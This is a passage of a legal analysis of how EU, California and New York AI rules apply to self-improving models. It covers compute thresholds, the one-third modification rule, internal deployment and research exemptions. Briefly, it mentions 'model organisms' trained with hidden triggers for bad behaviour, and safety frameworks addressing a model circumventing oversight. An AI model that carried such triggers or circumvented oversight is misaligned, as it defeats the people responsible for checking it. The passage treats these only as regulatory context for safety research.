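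A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. This often means before training starts, because companies allocate compute for large runs in advance. The provider may argue that its model is an exception because it lacks high-impact capabilities, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission considers that a model that needs them still poses the risk.

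### What goes into the total

For the higher threshold, compute accumulates over the model's development. Recital 111 includes pre-training (the first and largest training run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model). As a general rule, the European Commission expects providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and then trains on the best ten, the provider should count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are public. This matters for self-improving models, which often learn from their own successful attempts and discard the rest. A developer that starts a new model from an old one's weights must also include the compute used to produce those weights.

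The total need not include compute used to test the model or to train auxiliary models that score its answers. Providers can also leave out compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs teach another model, a technique called distillation.

Developers may also leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead researchers to a more efficient training method. In Case C, a model runs these experiments and applies the lessons directly to its successor's training code. Read literally, the exclusion does not cover this case, so the general rule would count the experiments' compute toward the successor's total. The Commission probably did not have this case in mind, and a developer could argue that its staff reviewed the results and so learned the lessons too. This may matter little for a large developer, since the successor's main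 training run would probably exceed 10^25 FLOP anyway. It could matter more for a small model that gets its abilities from a large number of automated experiments.

### One model throughout its life

Developers now make models by fine-tuning, merging and distilling other models, so it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission defines a model broadly. It starts with the large pre-training run and treats everything the provider does to the model afterwards, or others do on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model, both before and after release.

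A provider whose model retrains itself every night therefore can't claim that last month's model was a different one. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, assess any systemic risk continuously and track total compute. Suppose a model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP before release and adds 10^24 a month by training on its own successes. It passes 10^25 in the third month, and the provider must notify the Commission. The Commission tells providers to monitor compute throughout the model's life, although Recital 111 mentions only work "prior to deployment".

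The same definition also leaves a gap, because a provider's changes to its own model never create a new one. These rules therefore have no equivalent of the new conformity assessment that follows a substantial modification. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's life, so a model released in early 2025 would keep its grace period even if it had since changed almost completely by retraining itself.

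A successor with its own large pre-training run is a new model with its own compute total. Further training of the old model is part of that model's lifecycle and does not create a new one. In Case C, the successor's legal status could therefore depend on which method the older model uses.

### The one-third rule for other firms

The test is different when another company modifies the model. Under Recital 97, modifying a model can turn it into a new one, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission considers whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the company as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, though this threshold is indicative.

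By the formula, the original training took 6 × P × D operations, and fine-tuning the same network on D′ tokens takes 6 × P × D′, so the ratio is D′/D. Leaving aside the compute used to generate synthetic data, a firm crosses the threshold when it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. For the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is more than 3.3 trillion.

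The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally. A draft from April 2025 had used fixed thresholds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the threshold for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model would have been about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed as in the Commission's examples, could do that much computation in about nine days.

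If a firm doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, it must use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

The new provider's documentation needs to cover only the modification. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the threshold and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* likewise describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional.

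For smaller modifications, responsibility is less clear. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, finds no rule on who must ensure that the modified model complies. It infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. Yet the Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider about the changes.

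### Ten rounds of fine-tuning

Suppose an outside firm obtains the weights of the model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. The firm's agent fine-tunes the model ten times, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP in each round. Each round uses only a fifth of the threshold, but the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. Whether and when the firm becomes a provider depends on how compute is counted across rounds.

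| Method of counting | The line | When the firm crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Each round separately, against the original model | 10^25 | Never |
| Each round separately, against the model as the previous round left it | 10^25, rising to 1.6 × 10^25 | Never |
| All rounds together, against the original model | 10^25 | In round six |
| All rounds together, if the firm cannot know or estimate the original compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | In round two |

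Orrick points out that the Commission's guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications count together, and advises firms to track them in case they do. The wording gives some support to counting them separately, since it refers to the compute used for "the modification". The purpose of the rule favours adding them up. The Commission expects training above the threshold to change a model significantly, and splitting that training into rounds doesn't make such a change less likely. Counting them separately would also let any firm avoid the rule by dividing its training into smaller runs. Adding them up seems the better reading, but a firm that counted them separately would have an arguable case.

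Compute is only an indication of a significant change, so the Commission could find one even when a firm stays below the threshold. If the third round gave the model a dangerous new ability, for example, the Commission could find a significant change after just 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights potentially important in deciding who made the modification. If it attributed the ten rounds to the original provider, they would all be part of the original model's lifecycle, and their compute would count towards its total.

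### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models (roughly what the EU calls general-purpose models) trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same definition as SB 53. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California's and New York's.

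In both states, the compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. If the original developer ran the self-improving agent on its own model, at 2 × 10^24 operations a round, the model would become a frontier model in round 36.

Both statutes define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. An outside firm that applies another 10^24 operations to a finished frontier model has not used that much, even though it is running a frontier model. A regulator could argue that the firm inherits the original compute, but the phrase "the person has used" makes that difficult. The original developer does not have to count the firm's work either, because the total covers only what "the developer" applies. Neither state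 has a one-third rule, so when several companies improve the same model in turn, perhaps no one has to add up their combined compute.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version of New York's RAISE Act went further, covering any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model. Its main test required more than $100 million in compute costs as well as 10^26 operations. The 2026 amendment removed both the distillation rule and the cost test. The distillation rule would have covered a small successor trained on a frontier model's outputs, however little compute that training used. Now such a successor is covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The definition also does not mention synthetic data or research experiments, so it is less clear than in the EU whether the compute an AI system uses to design its successor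 counts toward the threshold.

Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations have transparency and incident-reporting duties, which are heavier if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modified model needs a new public report, so each largely sets its own standard for what counts as a new version.

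### Where Cases B and D fall

The coding agent in Case B rewrites only its scaffolding, so it adds nothing to any of these totals, no matter how often it runs the underlying model. Even an improvement as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's would count as zero FLOP.

The Commission's broader test of significant change does not cover the vendor in Case B either, because it concerns changes to the model rather than building a model into a system. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives a customer-facing chatbot as an example of integration without material modification, and the vendor is in much the same position.

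Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects that the Act treats systemic risk mainly as a technical property of models and overlooks the settings in which people deploy them. Case B fits this criticism well, since everything that changes is outside the model. Recital 110 partly answers the criticism by listing a model's level of autonomy and access to tools among the influences on systemic risk. If the underlying model carries systemic risk, its provider should therefore consider what agents might do with it. But the provider has to assess agents in general, and may never see how the agent in Case B has changed itself.

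In Case D the weights do change, but a small firm is unlikely to reach the threshold with a powerful model. Eight H100s running at half speed for a year perform about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so the firm would need about 80 years to perform a third of the computation used to train a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model. One weaker model in the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The same eight chips would reach a third of that in a little over four months. The rule is therefore more likely to apply to a small firm that heavily retrains a weak model than to one that lightly retrains a strong model, although the second is probably more dangerous. Even after crossing the threshold, the firm would be a provider only if it also placed the modified model on the market.

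If the modifying firm stays below the compute threshold, the original developer remains responsible, on Orrick's reading. Orrick suggests that providers use their licences to require users to report modifications and let the provider audit them. These terms suit open-weight models poorly. To qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, a provider must let anyone modify and redistribute the model freely, subject only to proportionate safety restrictions. Providers of systemic-risk models can't use those exemptions anyway, so they would lose nothing by adding the terms, but they would struggle to enforce them against unknown downloaders.

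### The argument that compute thresholds miss self-improvement

These cases point towards a general objection, which has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A compute threshold applies only when training takes more than a set number of operations.
2. A system can improve itself a great deal with little or no training compute.
3. The danger comes from what a system can do, whatever compute went into it.
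4. Therefore, a system can become dangerous without crossing the threshold.

The first premise is true of California and New York, where 10^26 is part of the definition and the statutes give no official the power to add a particular model below it. It is only partly true of the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include benchmark results, number of users, level of autonomy and the tools the model can use, so gains from scaffolding could be part of the evidence.

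Designation still has limits as a way to regulate self-improving systems. It applies to models, so in Case B the duties would fall on the company that made the underlying model, not the agent's vendor. Those duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider can request a reassessment after six months. The Commission also has to know that the model exists and how capable it has become, which may be difficult when a small firm's agent is improving a model on the firm's own machines.

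Experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the seed improver of Zelikman and colleagues, neither of which trained a model, support the second premise. The law firm Linklaters, in its commentary *Are we approaching the foothills of GenAI recursive self-improvement*, expects that better algorithms may account for most of the near-term progress in AI, and that regulators will find such improvements harder to evaluate than compute. It is less certain that a weak system can get very far this way, because the seed improver did poorly with weaker models. If self-improvement mostly requires a strong starting model, that model will often be above the threshold already, and at least its developer will have duties. This is increasingly plausible in the EU. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models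 to pass 10^25 within months. This argument becomes weaker as better algorithms reduce the compute a strong model needs.

Few people would dispute the third premise, and the Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. Compute is still practical to use because a company can calculate it before training. The company then knows in advance whether it will have duties, and it can notify the regulator before the model exists. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model to test. SB 53 requires officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers can tell beforehand that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Self-improvement somewhat weakens this case for compute thresholds, because total compute is hard to predict when an agent decides how many rounds of training to run, unless its operator has capped it.

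The European Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law, and can add benchmarks to account for better algorithms and hardware. According to its FAQ, it must adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary. Much of the political pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a revision. Raising the threshold would make sense if training with 10^25 FLOP had become ordinary, but it would also leave more models that improve by other means unregulated by the threshold. A revision aimed at self-improvement would have to add capability benchmarks.

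California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes. The legislature stated in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. New York's annual reports, which begin in 2028, must also include any recommended updates to the law.

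Even with benchmarks, the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities could leave a gap, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. The European Commission expects the required level to rise as the leading models improve. Suppose that in 2028 a small firm's system improves itself to the level that made a model high-impact in 2026. If the leading models are far more capable by then, the Commission might be unable to designate the system on its capabilities alone, even though the system could do as much harm as the 2026 model.

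## Whether EU law covers models used only inside the company

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. The developer in Case C has not released its model and uses it only to build the successor. If the Act doesn't cover this internal use, those duties don't apply, however far the model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

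Companies routinely use their models before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and METR found in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a detailed legal analysis that cites both examples, concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal use, apart from a narrow exception for scientific research, but treats the matter as open. An earlier version of the chapter was more confident. In its summary of that version, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research called the main argument for excluding internal models unpersuasive. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also reads the Act as covering internal systems, with the same exception.

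A company can fall within the Act's scope and still have few duties under it. An agent that only does AI research isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list that use. If the Act covered the research agent in Case C only as a system, the developer would have to do little more than support its staff's AI literacy, a duty the European Union softened in its 2026 amendments. The duties that matter for self-improvement are those for systemic-risk models, and they apply only if the Act covers the model inside the agent. The system's status still matters, because a model can come under the Act through the system that contains it.

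### Four routes to an internal system

The EU AI Act most clearly reaches internal use through Article 2, which applies the Act to any provider that puts an AI system into service in the Union, wherever the company is based. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act doesn't define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making available. The intended purpose is whatever use the provider intends, so an agent that a company builds for its own researchers has one. The Act's definition of an AI system also doesn't distinguish between users inside and outside the company.

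An American developer that lets researchers in its Paris office use the agent would therefore be putting it into service in the Union. "Own use" can hardly mean anything else. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own branches has put it into service without selling it, and the definition does not treat AI companies differently. It is less certain that the agent is put into service "in the Union" if it runs on servers in Texas.

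Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market". Article 3(9) defines this as making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Act does not define "commercial activity". The Commission's Blue Guide describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation includes use in the trader's own business. If the term is read the same way in the AI Act, a developer places an agent on the market when it first gives the agent to its European staff for their work.

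Pistillo doubts this reading, and the doubts seem justified. It would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and legislators rarely define two terms to cover the same thing. The definition of putting into service also refers to own use "in the Union", while the one for placing on the market relies on use "on the Union market". The deforestation regulation explicitly includes use in the company's own business, but the AI Act has no similar wording for placing on the market.

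Article 2(1)(b) separately covers deployers established or located in the Union, regardless of who built the system or where. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", and the definition excludes only personal, non-professional use. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's technical staff in the Union could qualify as deployers. That reading is strained, because employees normally use a work tool under their employer's authority. The company is the more natural deployer, and it is easier to locate in the Union if it has a subsidiary there than if it has only a few remote employees there.

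Finally, Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people in the Union use what their system produces. Recital 12 lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. Suppose the agent in Case C runs only in California, and the developer sends the agent's experimental results to a team in Munich. Once the team uses them, the Act covers the system, even though nobody in the Union has had access to it.

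It is unclear how far this extends. Training code is also content, and the successor that the developer eventually sells in Europe is a product of that code. Pistillo's example covers only research results that European staff use. A court would probably want a similar limit, because otherwise EU law would cover the AI tools that helped write almost any program sold in the Union.

### How a model comes in through its system

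Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. On a quick reading, the Act therefore doesn't apply to a model while its developer uses it only internally.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* complicates this. Four consecutive sentences bear on Case C, and they alternate between extending the rules and limiting them:

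1. When a provider builds its own model into its own system, and that system goes on the market or into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
2. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply to a company's own model that serves purely internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
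3. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
4. The definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models that serve only research, development and prototyping before their placing on the market.

Pistillo's case for covering internal models relies mainly on the sentence in Recital 97 about building a model into a system. To do research, a model needs tools, access to the company's code, computing power and permission to start training runs, and a model that has all this is part of a system. If the developer has put that system into service for its own use, the model inside it counts as placed on the market, and the model rules apply. Pistillo cites AlphaEvolve as one example of such a system. On this reading, the Act leaves out only internal models that nobody has yet built into a system, and these are of little practical use.

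Pistillo also argues from consistency that if the Act excluded both internal general-purpose models and the systems that contain them, it would cover a company's internal use of its weaker, narrower models but not its most capable ones. This would be an odd result for a law that ties its heaviest model duties to systemic risk. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act could exclude the models without excluding the systems. An opponent can accept that the research agent is a system in service and deny only that separate duties apply to the model. The Act would then cover every internal system on the same terms but impose no duties specific to powerful internal models, which is what the opponent thinks the legislators chose.

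### The case for leaving internal models out

Opponents of coverage can cite Article 3(63), and an article carries more weight than a recital. It defines a general-purpose AI model and excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The model in Case C is unreleased and does research and development, so, read literally, the exclusion means it isn't a general-purpose AI model. On that reading, it can't be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk either, so the word "always" in Recital 97 would not help the case for coverage.

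One reply is that the exclusion is meant for prototypes being researched, not for finished models that carry out research. The wording doesn't settle this, since "used for research" fits both. The other reply is that the exclusion ends once the model is on the market, which under Recital 97 happens as soon as the developer puts the research agent into service. But this assumes that Recital 97's rule on integration takes priority over the exclusion. Someone who starts from the exclusion can answer that a model used only for research has not yet been placed on the market, so the integration rule doesn't apply.

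Recital 97 also limits the duties for purely internal processes, which Pistillo covers only in a footnote. Schnurr gives this limit more weight, reading it to mean that a company that modifies a general-purpose model for its own internal use should in principle have no provider duties, even if the modification is large enough to make it a provider. But Schnurr objects that each of the conditions is vague. For instance, a back-office model may gradually come to support a service for customers, although the company has never supplied the model to anyone. Schnurr also treats the sentence on systemic risk as an exception that removes the protection for internal processes. If so, the protection would not help the developer in Case C, whose model is well above 10^25 FLOP. The developer could reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply to a model by their own terms.

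The ordinary meaning of "market" favours the opponents of coverage. Few people would say that a tool used only inside a company is on the market. A legislature that wants to regulate internal use can also mention it explicitly, as California's did in SB 53.

Pistillo cites case law of the EU's Court of Justice for the principle that a recital can clarify a rule but can't depart from the provisions of the act itself, and uses it against Recital 109, which seems to offer a wider research exemption than Article 2(6) allows. The same principle weakens the argument for coverage, since only Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market because of the system around it. It also weakens the limit on duties for internal processes, which no article contains either. Supporters of coverage can answer that Recital 97 only interprets Article 3(10), whose reference to supply for use in a commercial activity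 is broad enough to support that reading. The broad reading of "placing on the market" therefore still helps them, even if it can't establish coverage on its own.

The EU amended parts of Articles 2 and 3 through the Digital Omnibus in July 2026 but left the relevant provisions unchanged. One of the amending regulation's recitals weakly supports the view that the law covers models used only inside the company. It makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and extends this to "deployers within the same undertaking". The legislators evidently expected a company or its affiliates to use such systems themselves. However, the recital doesn't mention unreleased systems, and its wording would equally fit a company that uses its own public chatbot.

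### What the Commission has decided

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address part of this question by giving examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Most are ordinary, such as offering the model through a cloud service, an app store or a download. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the examples also include a company's internal use of a model, where that use is essential to providing outsiders with a product or service, or where it affects the rights of people in the Union.

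Recital 97 lifts the duties when internal use is neither essential to an outside product nor a threat to anyone's rights. The Commission's example is consistent with this, since it treats internal use as placing on the market when the use is essential to such a product or threatens rights. Pistillo cites the example in support of the broad reading but quotes only the part about internal processes and omits the condition. The full example does not suggest that all internal use counts as placing on the market.

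Case C may well meet the condition anyway. The model's work leads to a successor that customers will eventually buy, so the developer would have to argue that this work is useful but not "essential". A company could fairly argue this if its staff could build the successor without the model, only more slowly. Anthropic might have done so in September 2026, when Claude was leading about a quarter of its model research and development. The argument is much less plausible in Case C, where the model does most of the work. The developer's better argument is that "providing" a product means supplying it to customers, and that designing the next one is a different activity. The Commission's example does not address research, so this remains unresolved.

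The guidelines aren't binding, and Schnurr asks for more guidance on the boundary. Neither Pistillo (May 2026) nor Schnurr (June 2026) cites a ruling on internal use. The Commission's enforcement powers over models began only in August 2026, so a dispute has had little time to reach the Court of Justice.

The text can be read either way. If European staff use the agent every day and its model carries systemic risk, the better reading seems to be that the Act covers the model. That reading gives effect to the words "own use" and "always", and it fits the Commission's example. But a court would have to read the exclusion in Article 3(63) narrowly, relying on a recital that also supports the opposite view, so a developer that refused to comply would have a respectable case.

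### The exemption for scientific research

The Act also has two research exemptions that could exclude Case C even if the Act normally covers internal use. Article 2(6) concerns AI systems and models used to do research. Article 2(8) concerns research on a system or model before it is put to use. Both are relevant because the older model does research on its successor.

Article 2(6) exempts a system or model, along with its output, if a developer built it specifically for scientific research and development and it went into service for that "sole purpose". Recital 25 confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when used for research. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department, or that the company intends to sell later, does not qualify. The exemption therefore does not cover most internal use at large developers, whose staff tend to use the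 same model for all kinds of work.

Two versions of Case C are harder. In the first, the developer takes a general model and builds scaffolding around it that serves only AI research. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo notes that the "or" might exempt a purpose-built system even if the model inside it is not. In the second, the developer trains a model and uses it only for AI research. That model would pass the tests of specific development and sole purpose, so its exemption would depend on whether improving AI models for sale is "scientific" research.

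The Act doesn't define "scientific research", but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo concludes that Article 2(6) exempts only research that isn't product-oriented, but acknowledges that the exemption may have been written for AI that assists science in general rather than for AI research.

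### The comparison with chemicals law

Pistillo separates the two kinds of research by scale and purpose, criteria he takes from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, and from the European Chemicals Agency's guidance. REACH makes a similar distinction and exempts scientific research from some of its requirements.

| | Scientific research | Product-oriented research |
|---|---|---|
| Scale in REACH | Laboratory scale, under controlled conditions, less than one tonne a year | A pilot plant or full production |
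| Purpose in REACH | Experiments, analysis, monitoring and diagnostics | Developing a product or developing a substance further |
| Pistillo's examples from AI | "Model organisms"; interpretability research | Making better use of AI chips; training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems |

"Model organisms" are models that researchers train to have a fault, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, so that they can study it. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network's internal computations produce its answers. In one of Pistillo's examples, OpenAI trained models with an old, GPT-2-like architecture and forced most of the weights to zero, which made the computations easier to follow but produced models nobody would sell. The work in Case C is clearly product-oriented under both criteria, because a large training run isn't laboratory scale and the aim is a better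 model.

Pistillo points out several weaknesses in the comparison. Scale is a poor test because some enormous research projects aren't aimed at a product. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, about 3,000 people signed the paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson. Scale would become a worse test if advanced AI took on projects of that size. Purpose is also difficult to apply, because general knowledge tends to end up in products. A model might devise and test a new theory of how networks learn, purely as science, and the company might then build its next generation of models on it.

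REACH also measures chemicals in tonnes because larger amounts expose more people. The AI Act has no equivalent measure. A FLOP limit may be a poor substitute because a small experiment that discovers a much better training method could matter more than a large one that finds nothing.

The result can also depend on which law is used for comparison. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, scientific research is to be interpreted broadly and includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. By that definition, a model dedicated to improving AI inside a company looks much more like one doing scientific research. The GDPR is at least as natural a comparison as REACH, the EU's chemicals law, since it concerns digital technology and the AI Act refers to it directly. However, Recital 25 of the AI Act sets product-oriented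 research apart, while the GDPR's broad definition does not. This is a good reason to prefer Pistillo's narrower result even without relying on REACH.

According to EOC's repost of the Commission's announcement, stakeholders have asked for guidance on both exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development. Guidance for those fields might clarify what "scientific" means, but it would not necessarily cover an AI developer that uses one model to build another.

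### Work before first use

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. This covers product-oriented work, so a company doesn't need to show that it is doing science. The exemption ends when use begins, and according to Recital 25, a system that goes into service as a result of exempt research must comply from then on.

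Article 2(8) exempts development work on an AI system before the system is placed on the market or put into service. In Case C, the exemption covers work on the successor, which has not reached either stage, but it does not cover the older model, because it does not extend to the tools that do the work. The developer could argue that everything the older model does is development work on the successor and is therefore exempt. But that reading would leave the narrow conditions in Article 2(6) with little purpose, since any AI system that helped to develop another one would be exempt, whether or not its developer had built it for science.

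The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Schnurr describes common practices that may or may not count as such testing, such as showing a new model to volunteers on a public comparison site, sending it some users' requests without a full launch, or giving selected business customers a preview. Article 60 provides a regulated procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems. General-purpose models have no equivalent procedure, so a test that falls outside the exemption may trigger the full set of duties.

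### Case C, stage by stage

Whether EU law covers Case C depends on the stage of development and the connection to the EU. The table covers the older model from planning to the training of its successor, if the developer releases neither model during that time.

| Stage | No staff or outputs in the Union | Outputs used in the Union, but no access there | Staff in the Union use the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
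| Planning the older model | Outside the Act | Exempt | Exempt |
| Pre-training it | Outside the Act | Exempt | Exempt; notification disputed |
| Post-training it | Outside the Act | Exempt | Exempt at first; disputed once testing turns into use |
| First internal use | Outside the Act | System covered; model probably not | System covered; model disputed |
| Training the successor | Outside the Act | Successor exempt; older model as at first use | Successor exempt; older model as at first use |

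Planning, which includes choosing the architecture, data and training methods, is the easiest stage to classify. Nothing exists yet that anyone could use, so the exemption in Article 2(8) applies. If an AI agent does the planning, the exemption still covers the plan, but not the agent.

Pre-training is also development, but the developer of a model that will exceed 10^25 FLOP may have to notify the European Commission early. The Commission describes this duty as applying to systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer that intends to keep the model to itself will conclude that it has nothing to report. If a court later decides that internal use by staff in Paris amounted to placing the model on the market, the notification will have been due months earlier, perhaps before training started.

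It is also unclear how the development exemption fits with the duty to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which under the EU's Code of Practice includes development before release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft and final guidelines. It notes that the AI Office had promised to clarify providers' duties during development, but that the final text contains no significant explanation of them.

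Post-training covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety training. Pistillo notes that Article 2(8) might exempt all of this or only part of it. But companies start using models before post-training ends. Anthropic has described giving staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with use becoming broader over time. A researcher who asks a snapshot to fix real code is both testing the model and using it for its intended purpose. The Act ties its duties to first use, but in this process there may be no single day when first use occurred.

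Once staff in the Union rely on the agent for their work, there is a strong argument that the system is in service. The status of its model then depends on how the dispute over Article 3(63) and Recital 97 is resolved. The developer would have a weaker defence if it also gave the agent other jobs. A model that screens job applicants or answers customers' questions as well as doing research is no longer used solely for research, and it may affect people's rights.

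The result is more favourable to the developer if only outputs reach the Union. Article 2(1)(c) applies to AI systems, and the Act has no equivalent provision for models. Under Recital 97, a model is covered only when the system it is part of is on the market or in service, and the definition of putting into service for own use requires use in the Union. The Act would cover the agent in California because the team in Munich uses its results, but it would probably not cover the agent's model. Since a research agent isn't high-risk, the developer would have almost no duties.

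While the successor is in training, it counts as in development and is exempt, but the older model keeps the status it acquired at first use. The developer will argue that the successor needs no separate notification if there is no plan to release it, and the Commission can object only if it knows about the training run.

None of these rules apply to a developer with no staff or outputs in the Union. Orrick points out that every example in the final guidelines refers explicitly to the Union or European market, in line with the Act's territorial scope. Most of the leading developers are American, so they could stay outside the rules by keeping European researchers away from their best internal model and its results. That would be a real burden for a company with large European offices, but a small one compared with opening its research process to a regulator.

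If the developer doesn't release the successor either, and uses it to build a third model, the same analysis must be repeated for the third. Suppose the developer keeps three generations entirely outside the Union and sells only the fourth in Europe. The Act covers the fourth, and its provider must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, including details of the development process. Regulators might then learn about the first three models from that documentation.

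## American state laws on internal use

California's legislature avoided much of the European argument about internal models by writing internal use into its statute, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act became law on 29 September 2025. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

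New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026, she signed an amending act that replaced the original text with one modelled closely on SB 53. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's law is in force.

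Both laws place most of their duties on "large frontier developers", the companies above the 10^26 threshold that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Neither law mentions self-improvement or automated AI research. They cover a developer's use of its current model to build its next one only as they would cover any other use of a frontier model.

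### Duties that apply without a release

Both statutes define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. The definition excludes access that a company gives mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so letting outside testers examine an unreleased model doesn't count as deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report with its risk assessments before deploying a model. The model in Case C is never deployed, so it needs no report.

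Separate duties apply to internal use. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from tampering or theft, including by insiders.

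None of these provisions sets a safety standard. California's law, in the copy that AGORA reproduces, requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires detail on how the developer "handles" each one. The company writes its own rules, and the state can then penalise it for breaking them. A company with a strict framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework, which gives companies a reason to keep theirs vague. The public can at least read the frameworks and compare companies, except for what the companies redact to protect trade secrets or security.

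The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, normally every three months. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying that office in writing. In New York it goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has to agree to any other schedule.

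The word "any" covers every assessment the company makes, but the framework determines when the company must make one. A developer whose framework provides for one internal-use assessment a year might therefore have little to put in the other three summaries.

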